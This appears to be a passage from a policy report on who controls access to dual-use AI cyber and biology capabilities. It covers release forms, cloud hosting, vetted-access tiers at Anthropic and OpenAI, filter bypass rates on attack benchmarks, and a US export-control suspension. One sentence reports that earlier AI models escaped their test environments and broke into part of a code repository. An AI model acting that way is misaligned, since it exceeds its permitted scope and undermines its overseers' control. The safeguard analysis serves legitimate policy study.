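# Who Controls Access to Dual-Use AI Capabilities: Ownership, Model Access and Supplier Concentration

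## How control over a dual-use AI capability is divided

A dual-use AI capability is one that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The usual example is finding flaws in software, which helps owners repair their programs and intruders break into them. Most people who use such a capability do not own the model that provides it. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, often keeps the weights private. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Customers of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, can only send requests to a copy on another company's machines and receive the answers. They can use the model only as long as the developer, any companies in between and the governments with authority over them allow it.

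### What makes a capability dual-use

The term "dual-use" comes from arms export control, where it covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, bases its definition on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise. Some rules use the term without a military test. One US regulation on pathogen research applies it to work that might affect public health, crops, animals or the environment. The Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's 2021 export regulation cover software made specifically for weapons and exclude software "generally available to the public". These categories fit general-purpose AI models poorly, because such a model can help with a weapon even though nobody built it for that purpose. AI companies use the term in the wider sense. OpenAI's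 *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), for example, describes cyber capabilities as "inherently dual-use" without mentioning armies.

The request "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), could begin a repair or an attack. Which one it is depends on whose code it is and what the person does with the result, and a developer cannot tell either from the text of the request. Developers also cannot easily remove the harmful ability through training. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that the general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy that made its Claude Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Refusing every request that looks like hacking would leave defenders worse off, because they would lose useful help. In a US government competition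 described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.

Biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data that can, for example, propose new proteins, raise the same problem in another field. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, points out that the models that speed up the search for drugs and vaccines could also help someone design a new pathogen or evade existing countermeasures. RAND, the research institute where she works, has tried to sort the tools by risk. According to its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, its index put 13 of 57 leading tools in the "Red" class, for high concern, and 15 in "Amber", for a closer look case by case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apparently citing the same index, puts 23% of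 the best tools in the high-misuse group and adds that 61.5% of that group, which would be eight of the 13 tools, are fully open source.

The risk from a capability depends partly on who can access it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) bases its risk tiers on capability, accessibility and possible consequences together. It rates a protein-design tool as moderate risk alone, but higher if the user can also get the designs synthesised. Companies control many of the strongest models for finding software flaws and sell access to them, whereas most biological tools are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that drug companies already restrict many of their own tools and data, and that open tools, some of them from universities, are the greater worry. A capability can be reserved for legitimate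 users only if someone is still able to withhold it from others.

### One request, from the user to the chips

Suppose an engineer at a hospital wants a model to look for flaws in the program that stores patient records. She uses a product from a security firm, which buys access to the model from a cloud company, which gets it from the developer. The security firm, the cloud company and the developer are all suppliers. Many requests take a shorter route, but this one shows all the places where someone can intervene.

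The security firm is a reseller, which means it sells use of a model that another company runs. Some resellers do this without permission. If the firm's software relays the hospital's requests, the firm can read, filter or drop them, and it can close the hospital's account. The hospital may not know what it is using. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that an interface can conceal extra layers such as content filters, and that the underlying model can change without notice. A reseller also cannot always pass on its own access. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI offers vetted access, which means access only for users whom a supplier or a government has checked and approved. According to the programme's help page, approved customers may not extend that access to their own customers or to downstream products, so the hospital would have to apply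 for itself. The firm and the hospital must both obey the law of the country where they operate. That country's government can forbid them to use a model, but it has no obvious means of making a foreign developer supply one.

The next party is the host, a company that runs a model on its own machines and lets others use it. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, does this through its Amazon Bedrock service. AWS's *Data protection* page explains that the developer delivers its model and AWS copies the software into accounts that AWS operates and the developer cannot enter. So by default, the developer does not see the hospital's request or the logs.

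An exception applied for part of 2026. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, Bedrock customers who wanted either model had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, which could keep them for 30 days and have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported the change, and the June text of AWS's *Data retention* confirms that sharing was compulsory. AWS had changed the rule by November. Under the later edition of *Data retention*, AWS keeps the traffic of Fable 5 and its successors for up to 30 days, may review it because Anthropic requires such review, and passes none of it on. Customers who do not opt in get an error message instead of an answer. Within five months, the right to read these requests had moved from Anthropic to AWS, though Anthropic still set the condition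 for access.

The cloud host can also restrict access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page describes automated checks for violations of both AWS's terms and the developer's. AWS may ask a customer to explain its use, and it may suspend access to one model or to the whole service if the customer breaks the terms or does not reply. Where a model runs also affects who controls access, because a government has authority over machines on its territory as well as over companies based there. In August 2026, AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* model card listed only one region, Northern Virginia, so a European hospital with permission to use the model would have had to send its code to the United States.

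If the engineer had gone straight to the developer, her request would have travelled through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the supplier's machines. The developer can then see the request, unless it has agreed to keep no record. OpenAI warns that its more permissive cyber models may come with limits on such zero-retention use, and on access through other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose.

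A developer can also change the answers users get without closing their accounts. According to TRT World, Anthropic planned to route sensitive cyber and biology requests from Fable 5 to its weaker model Opus 4.8, so users would still get a reply. OpenAI has loosened restrictions for some customers. It fine-tuned GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to refuse less, and it offers the model only to defenders who prove their identity.

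The developer's own government can restrict access for many users at once, without reviewing individual requests. TRT World reports that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for non-US persons, and that it complied. An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before giving foreigners certain goods, software or technology.

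Chips are the bottom layer of control. A developer may own its computing clusters or rent them, as OpenAI did from Microsoft to train its models. The owner can end the contract or switch off the power, which would stop every user at once. The chip's manufacturer can do much less. The Centre for Future Generations found in 2024 that existing chips had no mechanism for switching them off remotely, so governments restricted sales instead. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands joined in 2023 by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. These controls affect who can run powerful models in the future, but they cannot stop a request that a user has already sent.

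### Four things that "having" a capability can mean

The hospital, the security firm, AWS and Anthropic might each say they "have" the model's ability to find flaws, but they would mean different things.

Shareholders in an AI developer may choose its directors and collect profits, but owning shares does not give them a copy of the model or an account to use it. Holding the weights means having a copy of the model that one can run. AWS holds working copies of models it did not train, under contracts that limit what it may do with them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also holds a copy.

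The hospital has permission to use the model, and most users never have more than that. Governments can lack even this permission. For example, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, told parliament on 5 May 2026 that the government had no direct access to Mythos and that people should not assume it would always get early access to new frontier models, according to ORF Middle East. Singapore's monetary authority had meanwhile called in the heads of the major banks over the risks that Mythos posed to them.

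Cut-off power, the ability to refuse or end someone else's use, does not depend on the other three. In June the US government needed neither shares in Anthropic nor a copy of the weights, because it had legal authority over the supplier. Cut-off power can also help defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs, to generate code that evades antivirus software. The provider can disable the malware by suspending the attacker's account. Malware that carried its own model would escape this, but as of February 2026 capable models were too large for that.

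How much a refusal limits someone depends on which other models they can use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that is about right, a closed developer that refuses the hospital's engineer keeps her from using the models best at finding flaws, but she can still use an open-weight model about as good as last year's best closed ones.

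### From private models to published weights

Developers choose how openly to release a model, and that choice determines much of what they can do afterwards. The idea of a scale between closed and open goes back to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Irene Solaiman, of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, placed generative systems released between 2018 and 2022 on six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and other components are also public. She treated gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Her scale puts cloud and API access on one level, but there is reason to separate them, because a developer that sells through a cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock can see much less about its users.

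| Form of release | What the user gets | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Nothing | Anything, including keeping the model's existence secret |
| Vetted access | Use, after approval | Pick users, attach conditions, keep logs, revoke approval |
| Commercial API | Use, for customers who accept the terms | Monitor and filter requests, limit their rate, block accounts, change the model |
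| Cloud hosting | Use, on the host's machines | The host can monitor and suspend; the developer sets terms but by default sees no requests |
| Published weights | A copy | Set a licence and remove its own download page; it cannot watch or stop copies that run elsewhere |

In every form of access between private and published weights, the supplier keeps the system and sells use of it, an arrangement known as access-based supply. The supplier can lose control over who uses a model once others have a copy. Solaiman judged gating unreliable for downloads because an approved user can send the file to someone else. Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Anyone running such a copy can also remove the content filters. A developer can use several forms of access at once. OpenAI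 sells closed models, vets the users of GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, and in August 2025 published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which came within 1.2 percentage points of a leading closed model in OpenAI's own tests of biological know-how and troubleshooting.

*Beyond Release*, which Solaiman wrote two years later with Bommasani and others, adds that a published model may be available without being accessible. It divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability and utility. Running a reduced-precision version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. DeepSeek v3 takes about $256,000 worth of chips. Smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model can run on a personal computer, with some loss of ability.

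A hospital that cannot afford the chips to run an open-weight model will rent machines or use a host that already runs the model, and either supplier can refuse to serve it. The hospital can still move the same weights to another host, whereas a customer of a closed model can use only the hosts its developer allows. If the hospital buys its own chips, nobody can change or withdraw the version it relies on.

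Whether suppliers should keep so much power is in dispute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes offering the most capable systems only through hosted or contractual access, with identity checks, logs and revocation, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts it as a benefit of published weights that they spread power beyond a few countries and laboratories. Both arguments have merit, but they conflict sharply over flaw-finding, because the log that exposes an attacker also gives the supplier power over a hospital defending its systems. One compromise is to give defenders more access than everyone else. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) explores such schemes and notes that they may need technical help from the companies that run models as well as from developers, which would allow more parties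 to refuse access. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", though it still sets the criteria for its own programme.

Determining whether a particular hospital, army or government could suddenly lose access to an AI capability requires identifying, case by case, who could deny it access. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists use to measure market concentration, and counts of models and owners are not enough to determine this.

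## Project Glasswing and Daybreak: developers choose who may use their cyber models

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI built models so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that they decided not to sell them to everyone. Anthropic first gave access to a group of partners through Project Glasswing, and in October it merged that group into a wider scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's vetted access began as Trusted Access for Cyber and now runs under the name Daybreak. Both companies hold the weights of their models, so they could decide for themselves who could use them.

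### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write exploits, or working attacks, and it did nearly all of this work without human steering.

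Anthropic described three of the finds. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The third was a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The maintainers have since patched all three. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Once it releases those details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had them in April.

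Anthropic held the model back for two reasons. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely, and it wanted the most important software repaired first. It also lacked filters good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new filters on a less capable Claude Opus model before offering anything like Mythos Preview at scale.

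The first users were eleven launch partners, all with headquarters in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in its announcement. It mentioned talks with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities but did not name any government agency as a user.

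Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the partners and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic also suggested that, in the medium term, an independent body of companies and governments might be the best host for such work.

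### From 50 partners to three tiers

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they came from more than 15 countries and that most provided critical infrastructure to many more countries. CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners* put the new total at about 200. The new organisations covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which were poorly represented in the first cohort. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. A month earlier, Singapore's government had told its parliament that it had no access.

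Anthropic chose organisations by how much harm an attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test favours big operators and companies whose software many others rely on. A single hospital would be unlikely to pass, though the company that makes its patient-record software might. Every new partner also had to meet security requirements before using the model.

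Anthropic thought 200 members were too few, and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It said it could not admit them without safeguards that were both strong and precise, which to its knowledge no developer had. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general sale with filters that block or limit its work in risky areas. Within days the US government suspended foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic has continued to offer one filtered version and one restricted version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. A member of the public and a vetted defender can therefore be using the same weights, and the difference in what they can do comes from Anthropic's filters and approval.

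Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a second programme that gave vetted security teams access to its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that this programme would soon cover Mythos too. The two programmes merged on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models have conservative safeguards that block most cyber work, and that approved applicants get weaker ones. The safeguards are largely classifiers, which are automated filters that check for signs of misuse.

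The merged programme has three tiers. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with a test reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges that require planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation, and gave the model five attempts at each challenge under each tier's settings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) provides the figure for Specialized Access and equates that tier with a run without safeguards.

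| Tier | Main work it allows | Who may apply | Users per organisation | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | Anyone | No limit | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | 34 of 50 |
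| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | 25 | 67.6% |

Anthropic's filters stopped every attempt made without approval at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 of the 50 attempts at some point. CyScenarioBench consists of attacks, so a defensive tier should block a high share of them. The test does not measure how often the same filters interrupt someone analysing malware for a legitimate employer. Anthropic concedes that approved users may still have permitted requests refused.

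The hospital engineer would probably fit Defense Access, which Anthropic recommends for most operators of critical infrastructure. An individual applicant needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must supply its registration details and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication. It must also confirm that it replaces its API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic stops accepting long-lived keys for this tier and requires phishing-resistant login.

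Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on outbound network traffic. An in-house team must prove that its organisation has a security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year, and must also provide evidence of its own skill. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on and malware protection. If an organisation exceeds its seat limit in the two higher tiers, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. All tiers prohibit certain activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

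Members also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires traffic to its strongest models to be stored for 30 days, including members' traffic, although members who already had an exemption can keep it for now. A planned system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let eligible customers store this data on cloud infrastructure they control.

### What Glasswing partners found

Anthropic reported that the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by the start of June. In October, it reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical.

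Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic and its partners. ETV Bharat notes that the numbers are based on 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings differently. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic considers the figures an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That seems possible, since most partners are missing from the count. But partners that found a lot may have been more likely to report, in which case extrapolating from the 33 reports would overstate the total.

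VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, tried to check the early claims against public records. It found 75 CVEs, the standard public identifiers for known flaws, that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 credited Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly credited Glasswing. VulnCheck concluded that Glasswing's publicly attributable impact was limited so far. Its count is little help in judging the later survey, because it covers only what was public at the time of the search, and a bank that repairs its own internal software has no need to request a CVE. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic's researchers found real flaws, but they cannot yet check the 129,000 figure.

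Finding flaws protects users only once they are patched, and patching lags far behind discovery. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that more than 9,300 patches have been released so far, equal to about 7% of the 134,500 flaws that partners and Anthropic had counted. The true share of flaws fixed may differ, because one patch can fix several flaws and the reports were uneven. Anthropic had written in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. CyberScoop cites a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which found that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI to find flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

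### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Despite its stated reluctance to decide who may defend themselves, OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders by the end of April, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). On 10 August, it split access into two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

The tiers differ because OpenAI restricts its models in two ways. System-level safeguards screen requests from outside the model. OpenAI also trains the models to refuse some requests, and they still do so when the safeguards are off. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, removed the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time. Daybreak Red gave access to a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to perform better at tasks such as building exploits.

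OpenAI measured the difference with its own test of requests about advanced techniques such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins. Blue membership made almost no difference on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% through Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The requests were deliberately offensive, so the results do not show how Blue handles incident response or malware analysis, which OpenAI designed it for.

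The specialised model beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, ExploitGym, but did worse at finding flaws and writing reports about them. OpenAI put the worse result down to shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, a harder test of exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 steps. A security team mainly looking for flaws in its own code may not lose much by staying in Blue.

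OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of the browser's protective barriers. It reported them to Google, which issued a fix under the identifier CVE-2026-15903, so this result has an outside check. OpenAI also claimed more than 400 vulnerabilities in a popular operating system kernel, three critical ones in a popular database and at least five in a mobile operating system. It did not name the products, so outsiders have little way to check those numbers.

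OpenAI became more restrictive as its general models improved. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the August launch came days after OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. When Astra came out in September, Blue membership did not lift its cyber restrictions. According to OpenAI's help page at the end of November, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less for Blue members. GPT-6 Astra does so only if the member's organisation also has Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol require Red itself. A Blue member who switches to the newest model therefore gets the same filters as the general public.

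This matters most to people who work alone. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November individuals could apply only for Blue, though OpenAI had made some exceptions. An independent researcher could use an older model with fewer refusals or the newest one with ordinary refusals, but normally could not apply to use the newest model with fewer refusals.

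### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to select Red customers only. These customers need separate approval to use it, and OpenAI must verify their security set-up. API requests must come from approved network addresses and from a project with Red switched on. Customers who keep no record with OpenAI must also set up Private Safety Processing. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, drawing on CyberScoop and TechCrunch, adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

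The model's headline results are OpenAI's own figures. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI says Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified all of them as high severity. In the Linux kernel, the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and produced working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system. On ExploitGym, it scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

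On another benchmark, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and failed only one, which implies a set of about 20. GPT-6 Astra, accessed through Daybreak Blue, refused them all. The results show how much a customer's access tier affects what they can do, but not how much of the gap comes from GPT-6 Cyber's better hacking skill and how much from Astra's refusals. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber also beats Astra on most cyber tasks when Astra does not refuse.

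OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cyber risk, one level above the "High" rating it had given GPT-5.6-Cyber. Another concern was that the model might act outside its permitted scope, because earlier OpenAI models had escaped their test environments over the summer and broken into part of a major online code repository. OpenAI included a simulation of that incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber left out-of-scope services alone 99.93% of the time without special instructions and 100% of the time with them. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so 94.49% of the time without them.

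Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, tested Daybreak Red models in a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that trip circuit breakers. The test is useful because a company other than OpenAI ran it on realistic equipment, though Dragos is an OpenAI partner. OpenAI refined the model's safeguards afterwards.

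Accounts differ on how many of the flaws now have fixes. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that owners had patched all the reported vulnerabilities. ETV Bharat reports that fixes are still in progress and that OpenAI has sent kernel maintainers 304 critical findings and proposed patches. ETV Bharat's account seems more likely, because the model had produced 948 kernel exploits and the announcement was only about a day old. The Vanguard USA also cites TechCrunch's figure of $1.2 million for the cost of the kernel project, or roughly $1,300 per working exploit. Many criminal groups could afford that if they had a comparable model.

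### How the two programmes choose their members

The rules of both programmes changed during the autumn, and the table shows them as of the end of November or the beginning of December.

| | Anthropic's programme | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access | OpenAI |
| Published criteria | Security controls for each tier and detailed evidence for Red Team applicants | General factors, such as identity, risk and intended use |
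| Individuals | Defense Access, including Mythos models | Blue only, with some exceptions |
| After a refusal | New application after seven days | No appeal procedure on the help page |
| Price of the strongest cyber model, per million tokens | $8 for input, $40 for output (Mythos 5.2) | $20 for input, $100 for output (GPT-6 Cyber) |
| Excluded countries | No published list | No published list |

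Anthropic publishes more than OpenAI about what it wants from applicants. A testing firm can qualify for review with any one of several items, such as full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, or a recent credit for a CVE. A small firm without such proof can submit client references and the names of certified testers. Anthropic says that meeting these criteria does not guarantee approval. OpenAI says it weighs identity checks, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, but it does not explain how much each factor counts. It also says that buying a contract does not guarantee access.

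Reasons for refusal are harder to find. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed an organisation's legal environment and the risks that someone might divert the capability or that a government could compel access. Anthropic also took a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By early December the page no longer included this list, although its evidence requirements for applicants had become far more detailed. Neither company publishes a list of excluded countries. From the October text, an applicant in a country whose government can order firms to hand over technology could have inferred that its chances were poor. The page now gives such an applicant less guidance.

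The US government has become more involved in Anthropic's programme. In April Anthropic described discussions with officials, and by June it was collaborating with the government on the expansion. SecurityWeek reported in August that Anthropic was widening Mythos access "alongside US government partners". Since October Anthropic and the government have jointly reviewed every new applicant for Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest blocks. Existing Glasswing members moved into the tier without fresh approval for the models they already used. A European grid operator newly applying for this tier to test its own control systems would need a review involving the US government, while the lower tiers require only Anthropic's approval.

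Someone who loses access has little recourse in either programme. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw membership "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants keep access to the ordinary models and may reapply after a week. OpenAI invites members to contact its support staff when a clearly defensive request is blocked, but this covers individual refusals, not appeals against rejection. Neither company's help page offers review by anyone outside the company.

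Prices have fallen since the spring. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third of what Mythos Preview cost after its credits ran out. Its price is also 40% of GPT-6 Cyber's, according to figures in C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber*. Customers may need more tokens with one model than the other for the same job, so Mythos 5.2 may not be cheaper to use. OpenAI also offers subsidies, including a $1 billion initiative for defenders of critical infrastructure and free scanning of open-source code. Cost is therefore probably a smaller barrier to using these models than getting approval.

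Anthropic and OpenAI also control whether a member can use the model for someone else. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product. A security firm's staff can run Mythos on a hospital's code and deliver a report, but the hospital may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Since the autumn, firms have also been able to apply to offer products that limit customers in the same way, but products that let customers give the model their own instructions are not yet eligible. OpenAI bans passing on access, but members of a partner programme may build its cyber models into their own products.

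### The argument over vetted access

The main argument for vetting is that, until other companies have equally capable models, vetted users can repair flaws before most attackers know of them. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Anthropic's partners and OpenAI's researchers have found serious flaws that people had missed for years, and at least some of the repairs have reached the public. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview openly in April, attackers could have searched the same software at the same time. Vetting also lets the companies trace and cut off accounts used for attacks.

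The value of the head start depends on how quickly defenders use it. If only a small share of the flaws found over six months have been patched when comparable models arrive elsewhere, defenders will have left much of the advantage unused. OpenAI already had a strong cyber model within Anthropic's window, and it too restricted access. The head start would end sooner if a developer released such a model without restrictions. Anthropic has responded by putting more effort into patching. It has funded open-source maintainers and offered Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests repairs and now runs on Mythos 5.2.

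Some security researchers told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Daybreak Blue, though meant to help defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Axios reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates. Attackers who download a model face no filters and have no account that can be banned. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but a weaker model can still be more useful than a stronger one that refuses requests.

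Whether the objection holds depends on the task. Anthropic lets anyone use its general models to review code and patch known flaws, and OpenAI allows similar work without approval, so defenders who need only this lose little. But proving that a flaw is dangerous often requires building an exploit, and OpenAI's models refuse nearly all such requests from customers in Blue, judging by OpenAI's own tests. Large companies with a red team can apply for the higher tier, so the restriction mostly affects freelancers, open-source maintainers and small firms, who also maintain much of the software that everyone else uses. Anthropic's terms are better on this point, since its Defense Access is open to individuals and covers confirming that a flaw is real, though not developing exploits.

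The companies reply that the checks are quick and access is broad. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days, and AppSec Santa's newsletter describes its writer being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. Reviews for Red Team Access take longer than the two-week target because demand is high. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak and that it is expanding access to GPT-6 Cyber over time. Both companies promise better filters, but neither has published how many applicants it rejects or how often its filters stop approved defenders, so the public cannot tell how much legitimate work the restrictions prevent.

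Another objection concerns competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has created a new centre of power, because competitive advantage now depends on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. Under Glasswing, the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the start, while competitors outside the programme had to wait. Anthropic could defend this choice by arguing that these firms protect many other organisations, but in April their rivals had no public standard against which to contest it. The later application forms reduce this problem for ordinary security work, though Anthropic can still influence who competes because it has the right to approve each product built on its model.

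Separate programmes also create more work for defenders. Approval from Anthropic does not carry over to OpenAI, and the two companies have different security requirements and rules on stored data. Even within Anthropic's programme, a company with several accounts needs approval for each. A large bank can assign staff to manage this, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source library may give up. A common vetting body could save applicants from repeating the process and could also hear appeals. Anthropic suggested something similar in April. But one decision by such a body could shut a defender out of every participating model, whereas a defender whom Anthropic turns down today can still apply to OpenAI.

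## The US government suspends two models: the export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which defenders may use their strongest cyber models, but the US government can overrule them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply in time, Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, including its American customers. The order lasted 18 days. That summer, the government also arranged to examine new models before release and to help choose their first users.

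### Eighteen days without Fable 5

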